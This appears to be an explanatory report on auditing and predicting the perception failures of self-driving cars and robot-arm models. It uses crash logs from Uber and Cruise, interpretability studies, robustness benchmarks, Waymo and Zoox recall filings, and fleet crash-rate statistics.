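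We can also work out from the log when the error became decisive. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. With those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The car could still have stopped in time 2.6 seconds before impact, but its model contained a stationary bicycle outside the car's path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late. The software then suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The safety operator had been looking down at her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

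Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The recording makes it possible to check Uber's claim.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. She survived. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' findings into one timeline.

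The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. About 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for one. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did. The car stopped tracking her 2.0 seconds before its own impact, and from then until 0.3 seconds before impact it classified her only intermittently. When she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, immediate braking would have avoided her completely. The car sent a braking command only at 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified obstacle rather than a tracked pedestrian.

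The car's model was also wrong after the impact. The software recorded a side collision, so it began to pull over a twentieth of a second after the car stopped. A side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped early only because a wheel slipped against her body, which put the software into a restricted mode. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified: the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her, and the car's own position.

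This evidence has weaknesses. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and the public version of Exponent's report is redacted. Short summaries can also mislead. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian, which fits the first 36 seconds of Koopman's timeline but not the last two seconds. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw that evening.

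Both cars kept readable records but had the wrong world model. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, and Uber's software reported none in Tempe. The records let investigators trace each error to a named part. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, says Cruise's recall concerned a "Collision Detection Subsystem", for example.

While the woman was crossing its lane, well before either impact, the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned predictor estimated that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Investigators could read this prediction in the log, but explaining why the network made it requires examining the network's activations.

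### Reading a quantity with a probe

Suppose a driving network has no object list, and engineers want to know whether its activations contain the distance to the car ahead. They collect many frames for which they know that distance from another instrument. For each frame i, they record the distance yᵢ and the activations of one layer, a vector hᵢ. A linear probe estimates the distance as

ŷ = w · h + b

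where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Training chooses them to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The last term discourages large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Fitting the probe does not change the network. Engineers then score the probe on new frames with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

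A probe can read a quantity that no single activation represents. If a network stores distance and sideways position only as their sum and difference, a probe can recover the distance exactly by averaging the two. But engineers have to know which quantity to look for. A probe for distance reveals nothing about a raised foot, for example, whereas someone reading an object list may find an entry that nobody expected.

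A high score also needs controls because it can have several explanations. A probe with thousands of weights might memorise its examples. Engineers can check for this by shuffling the labels and retraining the probe, which should bring the score close to zero. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the target. Liao and Cao (2026) faced this problem in *Present but Not Remembered* when they tested whether vision-language-action models keep information about the past.

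Liao and Cao tested three models that control robot arms: Octo-Small, Octo-Base and CronusVLA. They used 250 pairs of consecutive camera frames with instructions, taken from recorded demonstrations. A probe could partly recover the earlier frame from the activations associated with it. But consecutive frames look much alike, so they first estimated the earlier frame from the current one and then trained the probe on the part the estimate missed.

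| Model | R² for the earlier frame | R² for what the current frame does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Octo-Small | 0.389 | 0.019 |
| Octo-Base | 0.362 | 0.015 |
| CronusVLA | 0.142 | −0.011 |

Almost everything the probe recovered about the past was also in the present. The figure of 0.019 came from the best of 81 versions of the probe, and shuffled labels gave a score near zero. Liao and Cao acknowledge that this test would miss anything more abstract the models might store, such as progress through the task. A similar test on a car could show whether it retains anything about a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van.

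### Information that the network does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. A layer might hold the distance to the car ahead in two places, while the next layer uses only one of them. A probe would work equally well on both copies, although the unused one has no effect on the brakes.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in robot arms. A linear probe on the late layers of each of five vision-language-action models (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5) classified the type of instruction the model had received with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Yet π0.5 did the task in 96.7 per cent of 30 trials when instructed not to, compared with 86.7 per cent when instructed to do it.

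The word "not" did not stop the arm, even though it could be read from π0.5's activations. But the model does use language. When the instruction was blank, its success rate fell from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent on one set of simulated tasks, where the scene alone does not determine the goal, and from 91.0 to 31.6 per cent on another, where the scene reveals more about the goal.

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the action changes. One way is to subtract the part of h that lies along the probe's direction w:

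h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

The probe now gives the same output for every frame. If the robot's actions do not change, the network was not using that direction, although it may hold the same information elsewhere.

Another way to audit a model is to copy activations from one run into another. Liao and Cao replaced the activations for the earlier frame with those from a different episode and measured how much the predicted action changed, both with the current frame intact and with it blacked out. In Octo-Small, the replacement changed the action more when the current frame was blacked out, but only when made in the early layers. By layer 6, the difference had vanished. Blocking access to the earlier frame's activations, instead of replacing them, gave a similar pattern with a small remaining effect.

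They conclude that Octo uses history only when it has lost nearly all of the current frame, but their figures show that history also has some influence when the frame is intact. On a scale where 1 means full use, replacing the history at the first layer shifted the action by 0.356 with the current frame intact and by 0.481 after the blackout. The lack of an effect at layer 6 is also ambiguous, because the parts of the network that compute the action may already have copied the relevant information from the history by then.

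CronusVLA, by contrast, relied on history in normal conditions and less so after the blackout. The probe results were nearly the same for both models, so only the intervention revealed this difference.

### Moving one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues applied the same idea to whole episodes. They recorded a model's activations while it completed one task, then wrote them into the same model, step by step, as it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. In π0.5, they overwrote two late layers of the part that generates movements. The arm should have looked for a cup in the new scene if those activations stood for "pick up the cup", or gone to where the cup had been if they stood for a place.

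| Model | Episode pairs | Completed the new scene's task | Moved more like the recorded task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% |

The last column excludes steps where the arm's movement resembled both tasks about equally. These made up 0.3 per cent of the steps for π0.5 but 60 per cent for X-VLA, so the two scores are less comparable than they seem.

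The effect also appeared on a real arm. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks and swapped activations between two of them, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. With the block-stacking activations, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials in which the instruction was to move the toy. With the toy-moving activations, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials in which the instruction was to stack blocks. The arm never did the wrong task without a swap, and did it once in 48 trials with random activations of the same size. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials.

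The experiment shows that those two layers represent where to move, not which object to find. Grant and colleagues also infer that these models replay movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this is why they fail when objects move, but the swap alone does not show that. Without the swap, the arm went to the object's new position, so the model was updating its target from the camera. A hand-engineered arm would also reach for the wrong place if someone overwrote its object list with old coordinates. Better evidence for replayed movements comes from benchmark results they cite, in which small shifts in object position reduced the success rate of OpenVLA and an earlier model, π0, to zero, and that of π0.5 to 38 per cent at best.

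### A cheaper test that sometimes fails

Replacing activations takes a separate run of the network for every layer and position tested. In Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, the two researchers compared this method with a faster approximation. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks, and altered the instruction by using a synonym, a broader term, the opposite direction, an object not in the scene, or no words at all. The effect of layer ℓ is

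M(with the original activations restored at ℓ) − M(altered instruction)

where M is the error in the predicted movement compared with the demonstration. If the altered instruction gives an error of 0.30, and restoring one layer reduces it to 0.12, the effect of that layer is −0.18. The method is called activation patching.

The approximation, attribution patching, multiplies the change in activations by the slope of M at the altered instruction. One calculation covers every layer, but the approximation is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant. Suppose a unit triggers braking whenever its input exceeds 1, and restoring the original activations would raise that input from 0 to 2. The slope at 0 is zero, so the approximation predicts no effect, although the car would brake.

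For GR00T N1.7, the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, no better than chance, and for reversed directions the two methods' results differed even in sign. An auditor who used only the fast method on π0.5 could blame the wrong layer.

Using the fast method, Wulff and Cangelosi found that both models reacted most strongly to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", and comparatively little to the name of an absent object. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. The ranking is less reliable for π0.5 than for GR00T because the approximation worked poorly for π0.5. Because they measured every error against the original demonstration, they could show that a word influenced the movement but not that the model interpreted it correctly. A model that correctly went right when told "right"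 would still have a large error if the demonstration went left.

### Looking for concepts nobody chose in advance

Probes and patching start from a question that a person has chosen. Sparse autoencoders are meant to reduce this dependence by finding recurring patterns in the activations without labels. They approximate a layer's activations as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a learned direction, called a feature, and most of the multipliers z are zero. Grant and colleagues used four or eight times as many features as there were activations, and allowed only 64 to be active at once. With so few active, each feature may correspond to something a person can recognise. People, or programs they write, still have to name the features by comparing the situations in which each one is active. From more than 520 autoencoders, Grant and colleagues identified 79 concepts to do with motion,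 objects and space.

Researchers can check whether an autoencoder has missed anything important by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation and letting the robot continue. Even an approximation that leaves little of the variation unexplained can omit information essential to the task. In one version of the test, researchers averaged the activations over the 50 steps of movement that π0.5 plans at a time. The approximation explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, but the arm's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent because averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. When they kept the steps separate, the success rate was about 81 per cent.

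Deleting a single feature had no effect for 28 to 92 per cent of concept-task pairs, depending on the model. Grant and colleagues attribute this to concepts being spread across several features. So if engineers delete a feature labelled "pedestrian" and the car still brakes, they cannot conclude that pedestrians played no part in its decision.

### Steering

Steering means changing activations to produce a chosen behaviour, and it offers a test of whether a label is right. If a feature really stands for "slow", strengthening it should slow the robot. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this without training an autoencoder. Part of each layer computes a sum

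f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + …

in which the vectors w are fixed and the input x determines the multipliers f. The underlying language model can translate each w into the words it makes more likely. The researchers picked groups of vectors whose words suggested "fast", "slow", "high" or "low", and set their multipliers to a fixed value while the robot worked.

In simulation, they steered OpenVLA on ten long tasks, with ten attempts at each. Steering with the "fast" groups moved the gripper 27.7 per cent further on average than steering with the "slow" groups. They then tested another model, π0-FAST, on a real arm with two tasks. One was carrying a toy penguin to a basket, with training examples that varied in how high the arm lifted it. The other was moving a toy seal to a plate at varying speeds. Steering with "low" and "slow" had the expected effects and more influence than adding the same words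 to the instruction or strengthening random vectors. Steering with "high" and "fast" made little difference.

In the speed test on the real arm, Häon and colleagues calculated the action each setting would have produced but carried out only the unsteered one, so that they could compare all the settings fairly. The arm therefore never moved under the "slow" setting. They also report that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and that "slow and careful" can be hard to distinguish from "slow and stuck".

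A larger limitation for auditing a world model is that speed and height describe the arm's own movement. An audit of a crash needs variables that represent things outside the robot, such as a person in the road. Steering could test the labels on those variables too. Engineers would strengthen the supposed "pedestrian" feature while the car drives on an empty road in a simulator, and check that the car slows. They would also check that it responds differently when they strengthen a "plastic bag" feature.

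### Screens and written explanations

Many cars already display a picture of their surroundings, and some networks can generate explanations of their actions in words. Auditing a model through either would be much easier than using a set of probes, if the picture or explanation matched what controls the car.

A car's display may not match its world model. For example, comma.ai's system does not steer by the lane lines it shows. Camera footage is even further from the world model. According to Koopman, remote staff described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood in the Cruise collision, but the software had recorded a side impact.

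If a network writes an explanation such as "slowing for a pedestrian" and then computes its action partly from those words, changing the words should change the action. If it produces the words alongside the action or afterwards, they are another readout, like the lane lines. Tesla's reasoning outputs seem to be readouts of this kind when the car is driving, since the company can detach them. Such readouts may not explain the action. When the robot arm carried out a task it was told not to do, its activations contained enough information to report the instruction correctly, but a correct report would not have matched what the arm did.

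Engineers can measure how often a model's explanations match the real causes of its behavior by removing the stated cause from the input. Suppose a car brakes in 90 recorded scenes and its explanation mentions a pedestrian each time. Engineers edit the pedestrian out of the images and run the network again. If the braking disappears in 60 scenes, the explanation named a real cause in two-thirds of cases. In the other 30, the car may have been braking for something else, or for several things at once. The edited images have to look natural, or the network may be reacting to traces of the edit.

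### Reconstructing Tempe without an object list

With these methods, investigators could recover part of a Tempe-style timeline from an end-to-end car.

| Question about the crash | Uber's record | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| When did the car detect her? | Time of first entry | Estimate from a probe on each frame |
| How did it classify her? | One class at a time | A probe's estimate, though the network may have no classes |
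| Where did it predict she would go? | Predicted path | A readable output or a probe, if trained for this |
| Why was the prediction wrong? | A rule that discarded her history | Evidence from edited images and swapped activations |
| Why did it not brake? | A rule that suppressed braking | The same kind of evidence, unless a separate program limits braking |

The "why" questions are the hardest to answer. An experiment might usefully show that the network would have braked if the bicycle had been absent, but there may be no single rule like Uber's for engineers to change. They would probably have to add training examples, then test whether the new network handles similar scenes and still handles the ones the old network got right.

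The probes would also be least reliable in unusual situations, where investigators would most need them. A probe trained on ordinary driving might have had no examples of someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road. If it detected no pedestrian, the network might have failed to represent one, or the probe might have failed to find the representation. Investigators could stage similar crossings on a test track, record the activations and test the probe on them. Even then, all four studies described here used robot arms, so they do not show that their methods would work as well on a driving network. The taxi-route networks trained by Vafa and colleagues are another reason for caution, because a probe could find the taxi's location in their activations even though those activations did not support a coherent map.

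None of this is possible without the right recording. Nobody needs to store the activations themselves, because engineers can calculate them again by running the same network on the same input. For that they need:

- the exact version of the network and of the software around it
- every sensor reading the network received, with its timing
- whatever the network had stored from earlier frames
- any random numbers it used, since π0.5 and similar models start each movement from random noise
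- the network's outputs, and the commands the car carried out after any other program had changed them

The sensor readings take the most space. Eight 5-megapixel cameras, at one byte per pixel and 30 frames a second, produce 36 gigabytes in 30 seconds. A car could keep the most recent half-minute and save it permanently after a collision. Compression would reduce the size but alter the pixels, so the rerun might differ from what happened on the road. Recording should also continue after the impact, because the Cruise car began dragging the pedestrian almost two seconds after hitting her.

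If investigators could rerun the original software exactly on Uber's sensor data, they could remove the bicycle, brighten the road or move Herzberg a metre to one side, and see at which point the car would have braked. They could not learn this from the recorded classes and paths alone.

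## Predicting perception in unfamiliar conditions

Before a crash, engineers have to predict how perception will behave in scenes that none of their cars has encountered, because they have no recording to rerun and alter.

A company that only wants to know how often its fleet will fail can make an aggregate prediction. If the fleet has made one serious perception error per million miles and will drive two million miles next week, the company can expect about two errors, and the chance of a week without any is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. This prediction requires no theory of why the errors happen, but it assumes that they are independent and that next week's driving will resemble the past. A case-by-case prediction concerns one new situation, such as whether a car will detect a fire engine on a street full of smoke, and the fleet's error rate isn't enough to predict that.

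In October 2025, after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, the American regulator NHTSA inferred from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week.

### A formula for fog

For a physical sensor, engineers can often make the case-by-case prediction from a formula. In clear air, the lidar light that returns from an object large enough to fill the beam falls with the square of its distance R. Fog removes a further share on the way out and again on the way back, so the returning light is proportional to

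e^(−2αR) / R²

where α measures the thickness of the fog. Take a scanner that can just detect a dark coat at 200 metres in clear air. Setting the expression equal to 1/200² gives its range in fog. In fog where a person can see about 300 metres (α = 0.01 per metre), the scanner's range is about 85 metres. Where a person can see only 100 metres (α = 0.03), it is about 48 metres. An engineer can work this out for fog in which nobody has ever driven the car.

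The answer is correct only if the fog is evenly thick and the echoes from its droplets don't drown out the echo from the coat, as they may in dense fog or smoke. But the engineer knows these assumptions and can check each one with an instrument.

A trained network has no such formula. Anyone with its weights can compute its exact output for a given image, but they need the image first. Engineers can photograph dummies in several densities of fog and plot how often the network detects them, but the curve describes only those dummies, that camera and that network. Detection may not decline smoothly between the measured densities or beyond the highest one. Because training is underspecified, two networks with equal scores in clear weather can have different curves in fog.

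The older robots have only a narrow advantage here. The formula predicts whether light will come back from the coat, but not whether the software will recognise the returning points as a person. Engineers had to test even hand-written detectors to find that out.

### Moving the camera, the lights and the mug

Without a formula, researchers can change one condition at a time and count the failures. They have done this most systematically for vision-language-action models, using LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei and colleagues, 2025) varies seven conditions: the camera, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of the objects. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark has 10,030 variants of the original tasks, including 1,599 that move or turn the camera or change its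 field of view. Under the official rules, models are trained only on the standard demonstrations and attempt each variant once.

The table gives success rates, in per cent, for two models. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the results for w²VLA, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports those for ΔWAM.

| Condition | w²VLA | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.6 | 98.2 |
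| Camera | 9.8 | 60.9 |
| Lighting | 87.0 | 86.8 |
| Object layout | 67.3 | 58.4 |
| Wording | 88.6 | 91.2 |

Chance explains little of this, since the standard error of ΔWAM's 60.9 per cent is about 1.2 points with 1,599 camera variants. The scores can therefore be used to predict overall success rates well for changes of the same kind and size. A score for one kind of change doesn't predict the score for another, since new lighting hardly affected w²VLA but it almost always failed when the camera moved.

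Knowing how a model works can sometimes help an engineer predict how it will cope with unfamiliar conditions. In w²VLA, a separate planner processes the instruction before the part that moves the arm receives anything, and the model's designers credit this planner with handling changes in wording. An engineer who knew the design could have guessed that rewording would do little harm. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) offers a similar explanation for camera changes. Most models output movements in fixed coordinates, so the same intention can require quite different numbers when the viewpoint shifts. A model that computed movements in a frame derived from what it observed succeeded in 69.7 per cent of the camera variants, compared with 98.3 per cent under new lighting. On that account, some of the camera failures come from turning perception into movement, and the model may have recognised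 the objects correctly.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 56.4 per cent of the camera variants overall, but in 88.3 per cent of those for tasks about spatial relations and 38.7 per cent of those for long tasks. The average for this network and type of change would therefore have been a poor forecast for either group. The newer models do much better than the original OpenVLA, which succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time with the camera changed and 8.1 per cent with new lighting.

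*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) is harsher about the standard scores, attributing reported accuracies above 90 per cent largely to "rote memorization of fixed mappings from the training set". Its tests change the objects, their positions, the wording or the task itself, and *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) states that each score is based on 200 attempts. This explanation fits the benchmark results that Grant and colleagues cited, in which small shifts in position reduced two models' scores to zero.

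The layout scores in LIBERO-Plus fit the memorisation explanation less well, because a model that only replayed memorised movements should score below 58 or 67 per cent if every object had moved. However, some of the layout variants only add distracting objects and leave the target in place, so a memorised movement could still succeed. The results of the two benchmarks may therefore be more consistent than they appear.

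In real use, several conditions change at once. If the camera and layout effects were independent, ΔWAM would succeed in 98.2 × (60.9 / 98.2) × (58.4 / 98.2), or about 36, per cent of tasks with both changes. They probably aren't, since a moved camera can hide a moved mug. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because seven conditions with five settings each have 5⁷, or 78,125, combinations for every task.

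Newer benchmarks address part of this problem. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) includes combined changes as well as single ones, can vary a condition while the robot is working, and sorts the changes by whether they mainly affect perception, reasoning or execution. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) also tests robustness across the whole path from input to action. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) uses 19 changes and can run 5,000 simulated environments in parallel. Some of its tests replace the instruction with random words or remove it, which helps show whether the robot was using the instruction.

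### Searching for failures in a simulator

Engineers can search for variants that cause failures instead of testing only those somebody chose for a benchmark. Scenic, a programming language that Seshia's group at the University of California, Berkeley helped to develop, lets engineers describe a family of scenes. A short program might put a van at the kerb, a pedestrian up to three metres behind it, and the sun anywhere between 0 and 30 degrees above the horizon. Scenic draws random scenes that fit the description, and a simulator runs them.

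A companion tool, VerifAI, chooses which scenes to try next. It scores each simulated drive by how close the car came to breaking a written requirement. If the requirement is to stay more than Δ from every pedestrian, the score is

ρ = the smallest value of (distance − Δ) during the drive

With Δ at 2 metres, a car whose closest distance to the pedestrian is 5 metres scores 3. At 2.3 metres it scores 0.3, and at 1.5 metres it scores −0.5, a failure. The search can then concentrate on scenes like the low-scoring ones. If one scene in 10,000 causes a failure, random sampling needs 10,000 drives on average to find one, and a guided search may need far fewer. The guidance works only if the score drops gradually as the scenes get closer to a failure. If a network misses a pedestrian at one exact sun angle and detects her at every neighbouring angle, the scores at the neighbouring angles don't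 help the search find the failure.

The failures it finds do not add up to a failure rate. When 30 of 500 guided drives end badly, the rate on the road is not 6 per cent, because the search went looking for bad scenes. An engineer can correct for this by weighting each failed scene x by

p(x) / q(x)

where p is how often the road produces such a scene and q is how often the search tried it. A scene that the search tried 60 times as often as it occurs in traffic counts as one-sixtieth of a failure. The difficulty lies in p. Companies can estimate how often their cars pass parked vans, but they have much less data on pedestrians who step out from behind one in low sun.

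A search that finds no failures is even weaker evidence. It covers only the variables in the program, and the program above doesn't include smoke, floodwater or police officers. The simulator's images also differ from a camera's, and a network may respond to differences that people don't notice.

Generative simulators, which use a trained network to produce the sensor data, relax the first of these limits. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera and lidar data together. An engineer can describe a flooded street in words instead of programming how water behaves. But someone still has to think of testing a flood. The simulator has also learned from data how floods appear to each sensor. If its lidar data shows the water as dry tarmac, the car may pass the simulated test and fail on the road. Engineers use the simulator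 mainly for rare scenes, where it is likely to be least accurate.

### Six recalls

Robotaxi companies must report safety defects to NHTSA, and their filings describe what happened when the software encountered conditions it could not handle. The cause field is blank in the first four filings below, so their entries in the last column are interpretations of the events described. All the filings concern Waymo except the one about smoke, which came from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

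| Condition | Filed | Vehicles | What the software did | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped, then drove on too early | Prediction and response |
| Flooded road | May 2026 | 3,791 | Detected the water, slowed, drove on | Response |
| Freeway construction | July 2026 | 3,871 | Passed closure signs or drove between cones | Recognition, response or both |
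| Heavy smoke | July 2026 | 105 | Drove into a fire scene | Detection |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered lanes marked as closed | Recognition |
| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Stopped, then drove on when the officer was out of sight | Memory |

The flood is the clearest case of a fault in something other than detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and continued at reduced speed. The car's world model therefore included the water, but it may have lacked something else, such as a good estimate of the depth.

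Waymo's first remedy was to shrink the operational design domain by using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. NHTSA noted in its reply that a full remedy was still under development.

Zoox's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (NHTSA, 2026), describes a detection fault more directly: the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". On 20 June an empty car drove into a fire scene that nobody had coned off, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Zoox found no similar events and updated the software in every car by 15 July. One event is too few to estimate how often the old software would have failed in smoke, or to show from road data that the new software does better.

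The construction-zone filing describes at least 13 events. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs on six occasions without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blames the May events on giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Engineers need to change the car's priorities if it represented the closure but ranked another hazard as more serious, and its perception if it didn't represent the closure at all. Waymo's update addressed both priorities and perception.

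All driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June, but the problem returned in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (Tiền Phong) reports that cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a coned-off area on 9 November. According to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times), California barred Waymo from its freeways and the company halted freeway driving across the country. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

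The other recall filed that day followed a collision in May. A Waymo car recognised a police officer's signal to stop and obeyed it, but then crossing traffic hid the officer. When the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found the software did not fully retain the officer's command while the officer was out of sight. Detection and classification had both worked, but the software was missing a variable for a standing order to stop, which has to persist without new sensor readings.

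Zoox had recalled its cars for a similar lapse a year earlier. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the company describes how a stopped car could start moving after it no longer detected a person lying right beside it.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

The school-bus fault began with a software release in August 2025 that changed how Waymo's cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations and no collisions. Testing the new predictor alone might not have revealed the fault, because it arose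 from the predictor's interaction with an unchanged feature.

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, which The Machine Record, an online register of incidents involving robots, lists as RQ26006 and dates to 6 November 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March.

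The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period after it lasted nearly twelve. If the fix had cut the monthly rate by two-thirds, about two-thirds of the incidents would still have come afterwards. It would be fairer to compare incidents per mile or, better, per encounter with a stopped school bus. However, a complete fix would have prevented all later incidents.

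At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out, then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The question suggests that the car's own model had not determined whether it was one, but the wrong answer came from a person, so changing how the car ranks its priorities could not have prevented the incident.

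These were ordinary hazards. Driving manuals cover floods, cones, school buses and police officers. In May 2024, NHTSA had already listed driving into construction zones among Waymo's incidents, along with collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Engineers could name the conditions in advance, but they could not predict which particular closures, or which interactions between parts of the software, would make the car fail.

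### Crash rates across a fleet

The Straits Times also reports Waymo's position that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce crashes that cause injury. Much of the evidence comes from two studies that Waymo took part in.

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates on surface streets in the same cities. Waymo's crashes came from the reports the company files with NHTSA, the human crashes from police reports, and the human mileage from estimates of traffic volume. The researchers reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo publishes its crash data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but the result also depends on how the researchers matched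 human driving to the places where Waymo's cars operate.

A December 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had two injury claims, both still open, while human drivers in the same areas would have had about 26. Chance alone could produce a count of two even if the long-run average over that distance were as high as seven, which would still be a reduction of more than 70 per cent. Outsiders file the claims, so Waymo has less control over the count.

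Both studies relied on counts of crashes or claims and on miles driven, and neither needed a definition of a pedestrian or access to the network's activations. Insurers have always predicted human drivers' claims this way, though nobody can specify or log a driver's world model. Learned perception therefore does not prevent aggregate prediction. If conditions stay much the same, there is good reason to expect the rate of injury crashes to remain low over the next ten million miles.

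A change in where the cars drive can upset the forecast. The overall failure rate is

r = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

where each p is the share of miles in one kind of condition and each r is the failure rate there. If 99 per cent of miles have one failure per million and 1 per cent, in construction zones, have 50 per million, the total is 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49. Doubling the share of construction zones raises it to 1.98, although the software is the same. A new release can change the rates themselves, as Waymo's did in August 2025.

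Identical software also makes failures cluster. If the 13 listed construction-zone events had occurred independently over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of seven or more on a given day would be less than one in ten million. Human drivers rarely make the same mistake on the same day because of the same flaw. A fleet can drive a hundred million uneventful miles and then have many failures in one week, so a margin of error that assumes independence will be too narrow.

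Crash rates leave out failures that happen to hurt nobody. If a car passes a stopped school bus or drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, its miles still count as safe. Deaths are also too rare to provide much evidence about safety. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 2.4 deaths in the 200 million miles that Waymo has reported, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 9 per cent chance of having none.

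## Proving a camera-guided system safe with a model of the camera

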